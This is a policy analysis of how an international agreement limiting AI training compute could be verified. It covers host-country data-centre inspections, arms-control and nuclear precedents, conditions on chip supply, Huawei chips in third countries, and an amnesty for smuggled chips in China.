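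The Belgian government therefore knew at least 20 hours ahead that inspectors would visit somewhere in the country. Belgium had only two sites on the list, Florennes and a repair facility at Gosselies, so the staff could make a good guess at which one.

Once inside, inspectors could search the whole site, including any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile or launcher. The inspection protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, let them bring tape measures, scales and radiation detectors. They could look at a missile from outside and measure it, but not open it. If they wanted a photograph, an escort took it with the inspectors' camera and each side kept a print. Inspectors could not interfere directly with work at the site, and had to keep what they learned confidential unless their own government allowed them to share it.

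Few visits were allowed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, short-notice inspections were limited to 20 a year for the first three years, and no more than half of a year's visits could be in any one host country.

### Where the missile precedent stops

The European hosts were allies of the power whose missiles they held, and both alliances supported the treaty. Malaysia and Indonesia are allied with neither the United States nor China. Their governments have also worked hard to attract data centres, so inspections would not help them get rid of something they disliked, as inspections helped Honecker do.

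Ownership is also more complicated for data centres than it was for missiles. Washington could commit to inspections of the missiles at Florennes because American forces controlled them. It could make a similar promise about a Microsoft data centre in Johor, but a Malaysian cloud company's chips belong to neither treaty party, even when the tenant is Chinese. China could make commitments on behalf of the tenant but could not promise that the Malaysian owner would admit inspectors.

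The missile sites were few and already listed. Richter's tables show 12 American sites in western Europe and 7 Soviet ones in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents of compute abroad. If the average cluster had 10,000, there would be about 100 clusters to inspect, not counting any that American companies run. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would reach each cluster once every five years.

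INF inspectors could visit only listed sites and had no right to search other buildings on suspicion, so the missile hosts' consent is weak evidence that governments would allow searches for undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention does let any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious place in another member's territory, but no member had used that right by 2025.

Data-centre inspectors would also be looking for a training run, which may be over before they arrive. Suppose a developer had 10,000 H100s and inspectors made four surprise visits a year at random times. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 116 days, and inspectors would have a 78% chance of visiting at least once during it. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would take little more than a day, and the chance would be about 1%.

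Even a well-timed visit could fail if the tenant had nine hours' warning. An engineer can stop a training job in seconds and start deleting the files, much faster than a crew with trucks can move a missile. A host agreement would therefore have to require the provider to keep tamper-resistant records between visits, and inspectors would come mainly to check that those records were genuine.

### Inspectors from an international body

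Host countries might find it easier to admit staff of an international organisation than American or Chinese officials. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends its own staff to inspect nuclear material. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency, which requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check that none is missing. The country may reject a proposed inspector, so it need not admit a citizen of a government it distrusts.

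The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement introduced in 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access. They can usually visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit some other locations to resolve questions about a country's declaration. The host may use "managed access", which means covering equipment or restricting the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer their question.

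Japan, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates have such protocols in force. Malaysia signed one in 2005 but had not ratified it as of 2024. All six countries also belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they have already agreed to let foreign inspectors into private chemical plants.

However, the IAEA checks promises the host itself has made. Malaysia would have made none, so it would have to join the treaty or make its own agreement with the inspecting body. Some older nuclear agreements offer a more limited model. A 1963 agreement between the United States, Japan and the IAEA provided for inspections only of nuclear material and equipment that America had supplied to Japan. A similar agreement could cover particular clusters in Johor rather than every computer in Malaysia.

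An international body would take longer to set up than visits by the two powers, since it would need staff, a budget and rules that many governments accept. It also could not inspect a site if the host country refused. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the IAEA could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council. The treaty parties might still accept this limit for data centres, because after a refusal they would at least know which site to worry about.

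### What each host has at stake

Most of the likely host countries have laws that let their own officers inspect companies, usually to enforce export controls. These laws do not give American, Chinese or international inspectors a right to enter, and training a large model does not violate them. A government could invite foreign inspectors to accompany its officers on an export investigation, but regular visits would probably need new legislation or a condition in each data centre's operating licence.

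Malaysia matters most because Johor has so much of the rented capacity. Its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 allows officers to search premises and records when they suspect an export offence. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, a 2026 commentary from a Singapore-based publication on Southeast Asia, describes Malaysia as the quickest government in the region to act and treats the permit as a sign that the country would accept tighter controls to protect its reputation. But the permit applies only to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so ByteDance's 36,000 B200s could stay in one building for years and train any model without a permit.

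The Malaysian government has strong reasons not to offend either China or the United States. China has been its largest trading partner since 2009, American cloud companies are investing billions of dollars in the country, and the November 2026 rule makes most chip imports depend on a US licence. Malaysian police and trade officials are already investigating alleged chip diversion, and the government could reasonably tell voters that inspections protect a legitimate industry from smugglers.

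Singapore has stricter controls and a more mature data-centre industry, which Fulcrum argues gives it more room to balance competing demands. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act lets officers enter premises and examine documents, and its prosecutors have brought fraud charges over AI servers. Singapore objects to enforcing unilateral export controls, but that objection would not apply to an agreement between the United States and China, so it might consent more readily, particularly if an international body did the inspecting. It would also want information in return, because its police have had little help from Washington.

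Thailand is in a weaker position. Fulcrum reports that in May 2026 US authorities linked the alleged diversion of servers worth billions of dollars to a Bangkok company with ties to the national AI programme. An inspection agreement could help Thailand repair its reputation, though it might also expose embarrassing facts about a favoured company. Thailand is an American treaty ally, and its largest trading partner is China. A 2019 law controls trade in goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction, but Thailand would need a broader law to cover the use of AI chips.

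A 2020 Indonesian regulation already requires private operators of electronic systems to give officials access to their systems and data for supervision. This is closer to what a verifier needs than an export law is, although Indonesia wrote the regulation mainly for online services. In 2025 the country still had no comprehensive law on strategic exports. It has long avoided great-power blocs, and in January 2025 it joined BRICS, which includes China and Russia. Indonesia would probably find a request from both powers, or from a UN-linked body, much easier to accept than one from Washington alone.

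Japan could run inspections competently. Its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act allows officials to inspect exporters on site, and the country has decades of experience with the IAEA. As a close American ally, Japan would probably let American inspectors see the Japanese cluster that Tencent rents. It would be less willing to admit Chinese inspectors, because relations between Tokyo and Beijing deteriorated sharply after a dispute over Taiwan in November 2025. If China wanted to check an American company's cluster in Japan, it might have to rely on international staff.

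The Gulf states have already accepted American conditions in return for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The United Arab Emirates also has a law on trade in sensitive goods. Because American companies plan very large data centres in the Gulf, China would have more reason than the United States to demand inspections there. The Gulf governments might agree, since China is a major buyer of their oil, but American officials would have to accept Chinese inspectors near some of the world's most advanced chips.

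### Terms of a host agreement

The INF documents would be a useful template. Malaysia could agree with China that inspectors may visit clusters that Chinese companies use, and then exchange notes with the United States. It could make a similar agreement with the United States for clusters that American companies use, and then exchange notes with China. The two agreements could share most of their wording.

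| Subject | INF hosts | Possible terms for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Listed bases and support facilities | Sites where one company uses more than an agreed number of chips, on a list updated every 90 days |
| Inspectors | Citizens of the rival power | International staff, or a team from both powers, with host escorts |
| Notice | 16 hours before landing, then nine hours to reach a named site | The same for the visit, but the provider preserves all records at once |
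| Secrets | Escorts operate the cameras | The provider operates the instruments and releases only agreed readings |
| Responsibility | The power that owned the missiles | The government of the company that uses the chips |
| Changes | None affecting the hosts without their consent | The same |

The sites subject to inspection would depend on the training limit. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the agreement could use the threshold in the November export rule, about 758 H100s, which would exempt most university computer rooms. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips, a host would have to open hundreds of small server rooms to inspectors, and many governments would object even if they were willing to open the large sites.

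The rules protecting other tenants would need the most detailed drafting. Unlike a missile base, a rented data centre may have several users, with a bank's servers a few metres from a Chinese developer's. Escorts could take inspectors by a fixed route to the declared racks and cover everything else. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the declaration and check the seals on any monitoring equipment, so they would have no reason to copy a customer's data or model. Before the visit, host technicians would examine the inspectors' devices, as hosts could under the INF Treaty, to make sure the devices could not record anything else.

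INF Treaty inspectors had the same immunity from prosecution as diplomats. If a data-centre inspector with that protection stole a trade secret, the host could expel the inspector but not put them on trial. The injured company would need another remedy, such as compensation promised by the inspector's government or the inspecting body.

Somebody would also have to pay for interruptions. If inspectors stopped a cluster of 10,000 H100s for 24 hours, the provider would lose about $480,000 in rent at $2 per chip-hour. Inspectors could avoid most of this loss by testing a few servers at a time, and the treaty parties could pay for the rest.

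In return, a host might ask for faster export licences or a guaranteed supply of chips for inspected sites. Help with staff and information could be nearly as valuable. Fulcrum argues that many governments in the region lack institutional capacity more than political will, because tracing a tenant's ownership through places such as the Cayman Islands requires records and skills they don't have. The United States and China could train local officials and tell them who really owns each declared tenant. A host would also want regular briefings, so that it didn't first learn of a violation on its territory from the news.

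### Why a host might refuse

The host country would bear much of the burden of an agreement made for other countries' benefit. Its officials would have to approve visas at short notice, escort foreign inspectors and settle complaints from data center tenants. If inspectors exposed a secret training run, investors might blame the host country, even though a foreign company was responsible.

Competition between host countries makes them more reluctant to admit inspectors. If Malaysia accepted inspections and Thailand didn't, a developer trying to avoid detection could move to Thailand, and so might an honest company that disliked having inspectors near its servers. Each government would have an incentive to wait for its neighbours to accept inspections first. Fulcrum suggests that countries in the region coordinate their export controls so that outside powers cannot play them off against each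 other. They could also coordinate to demand more in return for admitting inspectors, or to refuse together.

Suspicion of espionage would be hard to dismiss, because a trained inspector could learn about a data centre's layout, security and other tenants without touching a server. Opposition politicians in Indonesia or Malaysia could also present the visits as a loss of sovereignty, particularly if the treaty seemed to let the United States and China police everyone else's computers while reserving the most powerful ones for themselves. Inspecting American and Chinese sites on similar terms would weaken that argument.

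A host might also sign and then cooperate as little as possible. It could delay visas, reject inspectors without good reason or take a long time to identify a tenant. The INF agreements limited such tactics with deadlines, such as 90 minutes to approve an inspection flight and 25 days to issue visas. Similar deadlines would help in Malaysia, but not much if the local office had too few people who could trace company ownership.

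### Why joint pressure might succeed

Host countries now worry about pleasing either the United States or China at the other's expense. According to Fulcrum, if they welcome Chinese investment without safeguards, they risk American sanctions that cut off their access to technology, and if they enforce American rules too eagerly, they may alienate Beijing and lose Chinese capital. A joint US–Chinese request to admit inspectors would remove most of that conflict. Malaysia could admit inspectors to ByteDance's cluster without appearing to take America's side, because China would have asked for it too.

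The United States and China would also have considerable leverage over host countries. The United States controls the supply of the chips, and Chinese companies are among the data centres' largest tenants. If both governments told their companies to use only data centres in countries that had signed the agreement, a host that refused could lose much of its AI business. A single deadline would make hosts less tempted to wait for a neighbour to sign first.

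The European precedent partly supports this argument. All seven hosts, on both sides of the Cold War, consented within months of the agreement between Washington and Moscow, even though none had reason to welcome inspectors from the rival alliance. But Moscow had far more control over East Germany than China has over Malaysia, and the western hosts had taken part in years of consultations before the treaty was signed. The United States and China would do better to bring Malaysia and the other main hosts into the talks early than to present them with a finished text.

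Joint pressure would also last only as long as the two powers agreed. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, China might ask Malaysia to suspend visits by American inspectors, or the United States might ask it to keep Chinese inspectors out of American clusters. The host would again have to choose between the two powers, this time with inspectors already in the country. It could refuse such a request more easily if the inspection agreement had a fixed term and an international body carried out the inspections, because it could point to a commitment that neither power could cancel alone.

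## Could suppliers make monitoring a condition of getting chips?

The countries that make advanced AI chips could refuse to sell them to any buyer who won't accept registration and inspection. This would probably bring most new chips under an agreement, because buyers have few other places to get them. It would do much less about chips already sold, and it would work in third countries only if China put the same condition on Huawei's exports.

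### How the condition would work

Belfield (2025) gives the fullest version of the idea, called a Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international AI agency would write safety rules and check that countries followed them. Member states would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could regain access by fixing the problem.

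Suppose a Malaysian cloud company ordered 10,000 chips. Before shipping them, Nvidia would have to confirm that Malaysia admitted inspectors and that the company had registered the chips it already owned. The new chips' serial numbers would go into the chip registry. If the company later turned inspectors away, every supplier would stop filling its orders. Belfield also proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for any chip that goes missing, which would give each reseller a reason to check the next buyer.

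Belfield argues that a buyer could not stockpile chips and then ignore the rules, because chips go out of date within a few years. That is true for a company trying to compete with the best developers, but less so for one trying to break a fixed training limit, since an H100 bought in 2024 will perform just as many operations in 2028.

### Who would have to agree

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the main bottlenecks. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. By comparison, Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods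 on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

| Supplier | What it makes | What monitoring there would add |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most advanced processors and packaging | A count of new chips as they leave the factory |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Warning of memory going to an undeclared chipmaker |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Warning of a new chip factory years before it opens |
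| Japan | Chipmaking machines and chemicals | Records of supplies to chip factories |
| United States | Most AI chip designs, and some memory | Sales records and the names of buyers |
| China | Huawei's and other Chinese AI chips | A count of chips that the other suppliers never handle |

Taiwan's participation is essential but diplomatically awkward, because Beijing considers the island part of China and would not let it sign an agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

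South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan already cooperate with American export controls, partly because they are US allies and partly because they share American worries about China. Belfield expects them to gain another motive, because a government that regulates its own AI developers will not want to supply a "compute haven" that attracts business by having no rules. Companies in the three countries would lose some sales to buyers who refused inspection, but they might gain much larger sales if the agreement reopened the Chinese market.

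Koopmanschap and Barten think production monitoring would remain workable even under a very low training limit, because each chip is tracked from the factory. As a last resort, governments could halt production. But proposals for AI agreements have paid little attention to conditions on sales. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include export controls on AI chips.

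### The nuclear precedent

Since 1970, Article III.2 of the NPT has barred members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make or process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards.

This condition covered only the material, not the rest of the country's nuclear programme. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy a reactor, accept inspections of it, and run another reactor without inspections. India and Pakistan both had some inspected and some uninspected facilities while they developed nuclear weapons.

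In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common guidelines in 1978. In 1992, after inspectors had discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them, the group tightened its rules so that members would supply reactors and other major items only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

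An agreement on chips should start with the stricter 1992 rule, which would require a company in Johor, for example, to open every building where it keeps chips to inspectors before it received any more. Under a condition like Article III.2, the company could buy 5,000 inspected chips and keep 5,000 older ones in an uninspected building across the road.

The nuclear system has worked fairly well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that have not committed to forgo nuclear weapons, and the NPT recognises five of them as nuclear powers. This is partly due to supply conditions, but also to alliances and domestic politics. Supply conditions did not stop the four countries that built weapons after staying out of the treaty or leaving it.

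Suppliers also made exceptions for friendly countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. In 2008 it exempted India at the urging of the United States. China, which joined in 2004, later built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. The United States might want similar exceptions for chip buyers in the Gulf, and China might want them for Huawei's customers.

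### Chemicals and the ozone layer

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets different limits on trade with non-members for different chemicals. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that can help make weapons but also have some commercial uses. Since April 2000, members have not been allowed to trade these with non-members, apart from some dilute mixtures. Schedule 3 chemicals are more common in industry, and a member can sell them to a non-member only after the buyer's government certifies that nobody will use them for weapons or pass them on.

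These limits worried even American chemical companies, which warned in 1997 that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out of the convention. The Senate approved it just before it took effect, although trade was only one of several reasons. By 2024 the convention had 193 members, and only four countries had not joined. But a determined government could still hold out. Syria did not join until 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, and then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients.

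The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, achieved the widest membership. Article 4 required members to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. It also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose customers as well as suppliers, unless it could show that it followed the same rules.

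By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade restrictions encouraged countries to join, and so did a fund, agreed in 1990, through which richer countries pay poorer ones to switch to safer chemicals. China and India both held out for that money before joining. A chip agreement could probably attract members in the same way, by offering a guaranteed supply of chips or cheap access to monitored data centres.

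Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not end cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists discovered this by sampling the air, but an inspector looking for a secret training run has no comparable test.

### How the Khan network got around the suppliers

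Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took home centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts, and Pakistan used both to build its own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s, his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

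Libya ordered enough equipment for about 10,000 centrifuges. To avoid attention, the network divided the work among companies in several countries. B. S. A. Tahir, a Dubai-based businessman, arranged for a Malaysian factory called Scomi Precision Engineering to make thousands of aluminium parts. Workshops in Turkey and South Africa worked on other equipment, and Dubai served as a shipping hub. Scomi said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted that it had not known their purpose. Malaysia belonged to the NPT but did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010.

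American and British intelligence agencies exposed the network after following it for several years. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts that had come from Malaysia. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later and handed over documents that revealed much more about the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The suppliers' guidelines and the IAEA's routine inspections had both failed to uncover the trade.

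A chip smuggler could not copy Khan's manufacturing, because many engineering workshops can make a centrifuge part from a drawing but none can make an H100. His purchasing methods would be much easier to copy. The recent server cases also involved intermediaries in trading hubs, harmless stated purposes and routes through several countries. Suppliers that made monitoring a condition of sale would therefore still depend on intelligence agencies to discover buyers who lied.

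### What the MIRI draft offers and threatens

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join their treaty, and access to chips is one of the main incentives they offer. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy and pay for the system. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto the technical body that did the daily work. Other countries would join as ordinary members. The Council could later expand to include countries with "specific leverage over AI development", which could describe South Korea or the Netherlands.

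The draft treats trade among members very differently from trade with countries that stay out.

| Item | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approved by default and tracked | Refused by default |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the Council agrees | Refused by default |
| Other advanced chips | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

Losing access to the chips in the last row could hurt a country more than losing those in the first. The last row covers any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in modern phones. A country with no AI industry might not care about losing access to B200s, but it would care about losing access to phones.

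Companies from non-member countries could still rent AI chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could end these rentals too. If a country tried to develop superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft permits sabotage and military force as a last resort.

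A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This requirement is meant to prevent a country from joining to buy chips and then leaving with them, much as North Korea left the NPT and kept its nuclear facilities.

### Objections to rule by two powers

Many governments would resent a treaty in which the United States and China made the rules. Under the draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees to it, so the two countries could change Malaysia's obligations without its consent. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, and neither the United States nor China can veto its decisions.

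Belfield expects complaints like those about the NPT, which critics say unfairly divides the world into countries that are allowed to have nuclear weapons and countries that aren't. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many advanced chips, might object particularly strongly. On paper, the MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT because its training limits would also bind the United States and China. But those two countries would start with most of the world's AI chips and would decide when to relax the limits.

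Scher and colleagues reply that the Council's membership reflects who has power over AI today, and that no agreement could work without both countries. They also want quick decisions, because a new training method could make an existing limit unsafe within months. Finally, they argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so other governments would want the treaty once they understood the danger.

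The argument about speed justifies emergency powers, but not letting two countries amend the whole treaty. The draft already provides emergency powers by letting the head of the technical body change some limits for 30 days. The last argument may not persuade a government that doubts superintelligence is near or dangerous, and such a government would see the trade restrictions as mere coercion. Giving the other chip suppliers and the main host countries a vote on permanent changes would slow the Council down, but it would probably win more willing members.

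### Chips already sold

A supplier that refuses new orders still cannot take back the chips it has already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. If all 4.5 million were as fast as H100s, one in 700 of them would be enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six months.

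Suppliers have some influence over these chips. A cloud company in Johor that owned 20,000 H100s and wanted to buy newer chips would have to register the old ones first. Nvidia could also offer repairs and technical support for any chip on the register, which might tempt some owners of smuggled servers if they also had an amnesty. An owner who planned a single secret training run and needed nothing more from Nvidia would have no reason to register the chips.

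For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the training limit falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before production monitoring does. Making monitoring a condition of supply would still help with the search by preventing the hidden stock from growing. Inspectors could then concentrate on chips sold before the agreement began.

### Chinese chips in third countries

A buyer who refused Nvidia's conditions might go to Huawei instead. Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a $494 million state AI project, according to a Bloomberg story in *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In September, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported that Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C but had not announced a decision, and that the number of chips was unclear.

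If Malaysia went ahead with Huawei chips, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* ("Malaysia considers Huawei chips for an AI project despite US warnings") (Сизов, 2026). Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for Egypt's government, and American officials were preparing a rival bid. Huawei has considered offering Ascend chips in Latin America as well, its regional cloud chief told Patrick (2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

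Even a modest sale could matter to a verifier. Suppose Malaysia bought 10,000 Huawei chips, each half as fast as an H100. Under the assumptions used earlier for smuggled chips, the chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days and one of 10^26 in less than eight months. American officials would have no records of the sale and could not withhold future shipments.

Huawei's chips are still slower than Nvidia's best and in short supply, but that could change within a few years. Huawei plans to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It is also preparing its own high-bandwidth memory, which could surpass what Samsung and SK Hynix now offer, according to The Star's *Huawei teases next-gen AI memory chip to take on Samsung, Hynix* (2026). If Huawei can produce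 that memory in large quantities, South Korea will lose much of its influence over Chinese chipmakers.

In 2024, Belfield thought China was years or even decades away from a supply chain that could do without foreign technology, and that smuggling was relatively insignificant. Both judgements now look too optimistic. The sooner the parties agreed on common conditions, the more influence existing suppliers would have.

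### Would China agree?

China would be reluctant to endorse a system that looked like an international version of American export controls. It has long objected to Western restrictions on technology, and in 2021 it sponsored a UN resolution criticising undue limits on exports for peaceful purposes. But it does not object to every supply regime. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it helps set the rules and has the same formal rights as the United States.

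Under the MIRI draft, China could normally buy Nvidia's best chips if it joined the agreement and the chips went to monitored sites. The United States would have to give up most of its restrictions on chip sales to China, which many in Congress would oppose. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify an agreement to share AI chips even today, but only if the supplier could tolerate the risk that the recipient would misuse them. An American president would have to decide whether inspections in China reduced that risk enough.

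China would also gain power over chipmaking machines. Under the draft, the Council must agree to every transfer of them, even between two members. Washington could keep blocking ASML's sales to Chinese factories, but Beijing could block its sales to TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Neither government would like this, and the threat of mutual vetoes might stop new factories from opening anywhere.

A looser arrangement would avoid some of these problems. The United States could put inspection conditions on Nvidia's exports and China could put identical ones on Huawei's, each under its own law. China would not have to approve of American export controls, and the United States would not have to give China a vote on where ASML sells its machines. A data centre in Johor would face the same inspections whichever company's chips it bought. But each government would be policing its own exporters, so the other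 would want to see factory records and serial numbers to check that no chips had been exported without the conditions.

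## How would a combined package handle real cases, and what would it miss?

A package of chip registries, company declarations, inspections and supply conditions would probably find most large clusters, but it would miss enough chips for someone to exceed a strict training limit. Smuggled chips already in China would be the hardest to cover, because declaring them means admitting to having smuggled chips. An amnesty could bring many of them onto the register, but it would somewhat weaken American export controls.

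### Why owners of smuggled chips would stay silent

Inside China, an owner has fairly little to fear. Reselling restricted chips is legal there, although whoever imported them may have lied to customs.

The larger risk comes from the United States. Its export rules forbid anyone to use or service a controlled item they know was exported illegally, so a Shenzhen company that registered 2,000 smuggled B200s would be admitting to an ongoing violation. American police could not arrest its managers in China, but BIS could put the company on the Entity List, and prosecutors could charge any manager who travelled outside China. Prosecutors could also use the serial numbers to find the sellers.

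The Chinese government would have its own reasons for caution, because a complete declaration would reveal to Washington how many chips had leaked, which companies had built the servers and which countries they had passed through. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire argues that investigators must find out exactly how many chips went to which data centres, because the answer will guide the American policy response. China's declaration would supply much of that answer and so help Washington design its next round of controls on China.

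### An amnesty for declared chips

The simplest remedy is for Washington to promise not to punish owners for chips they declare by a deadline, such as the 120 days the MIRI draft allows for the first register. BIS would authorise the owners to keep using the chips at monitored sites. The promise could exclude people who lied to server makers, so the Supermicro prosecutions could continue.

China could also offer money, by buying the chips or subsidising electricity at monitored sites, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Buying all the chips would be expensive. Epoch AI's figures imply that the servers in the Supermicro case cost about $31,000 per chip, and that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. With that markup, the 466,000 chips in its estimate would cost $22 billion to $29 billion, though many are older models worth much less. Subsidised hosting would be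 cheaper, and sellers would be easy to approach because they advertise. Among the online server listings that CNAS (2025) collected, those that stated a quantity offered about 1,200 GPUs on average.

The main objection is that an amnesty rewards smuggling. A company that broke the rules would legally keep its B200s, while a competitor that obeyed them would have only weaker chips. Smugglers might also rush to bring in more chips once they heard negotiators were discussing an amnesty.

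A cut-off date in the past would reduce the second problem. If the amnesty covered only chips that reached China before the talks became public, later shipments would not qualify. But the owners of those chips would still have a reason to hide them, so the deal might need to offer them harsher terms, such as surrendering the chips for less than they paid. The US tax authority used a similar approach to hidden foreign bank accounts between 2009 and 2018. More than 56,000 taxpayers came forward and paid about $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. They avoided prosecution but paid more than they would have if they had reported the accounts from the start.

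The objection also overlooks that refusing an amnesty would not deprive owners of their chips. The chips are already in China and probably running, and Washington has no practical way to take them back. An amnesty limited to owners, with an early cut-off date, would give up some deterrence in return for knowing where the chips are. That seems a reasonable trade if the alternative is a false declaration.

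### Limits on how governments may use a declaration

Owners would also need to believe that nobody would use their declarations for any other purpose. Witness immunity in American law is one model for this. Prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity cannot use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against that witness, but they can still use evidence they obtained independently.

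A technical arrangement could make the promise more credible. Server makers would give their sales records to a neutral body, and China would give it the register. The body would match the serial numbers and tell Washington only how many smuggled chips the owners had declared. After the deadline, it would release the serial numbers that nobody had declared. Investigators could pursue those chips, and owners who had declared theirs would stay off the list.

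The MIRI draft does nearly the opposite, requiring its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That helps both governments check the body's work, but it would also give the United States the serial numbers of smuggled chips. The draft would need an exception for those numbers.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the general requirement "filterability". The evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else an inspector might learn, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley adds that nobody has shown this to be possible against a determined government. The total number of declared chips would still reveal something. If China declared 600,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, members of Congress who hadn't seen any serial numbers could still demand tighter controls.

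### Lawful chips in exchange

Washington could also offer a lawful supply of chips, but its offer so far has not been very attractive. In December 2025 President Trump said American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), Chinese authorities would reportedly limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidy programmes. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that the licensed chips were still not selling nine months later.

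Blackwell chips would be a better offer, but Congress may soon rule them out. McGuire expects the AI Overwatch Act to pass by the end of 2026, and it would put the restrictions on selling Blackwells to China into law for at least 18 months. A president who wanted to trade the chips for declarations would then have to wait or persuade Congress to change the law.

Renting might be easier to agree on. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a scenario where Chinese companies rent American compute through the largest American cloud companies. A verifier working for the United States would like this, because those companies must obey American law. Rhodium estimates that the United States would then have three to five times as much compute as Chinese firms could use in 2030, down from a peak of seven times in 2027. If Washington instead enforced strict controls, the ratio would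 reach 12 in 2027 and between 5 and 17 in 2030, depending on how many chips China made itself. Lawful supply would therefore shrink the American lead in compute. China might also refuse, since renting would make its developers more dependent on companies that Washington can order to cut them off.

### What Washington would have to disclose

China would not disclose its smuggled chips while American companies kept their own clusters secret. The United States would have to list its companies' sites at home and abroad, including the data centres they are building in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Gulf, and give the number of chips at each. It would also have to release enough sales records for China to check the totals.

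American officials would worry that China could use such a list to choose targets in a war or to decide which host countries to pressure. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, such as those used by intelligence agencies, but the chips at those sites would still have to be on the register.

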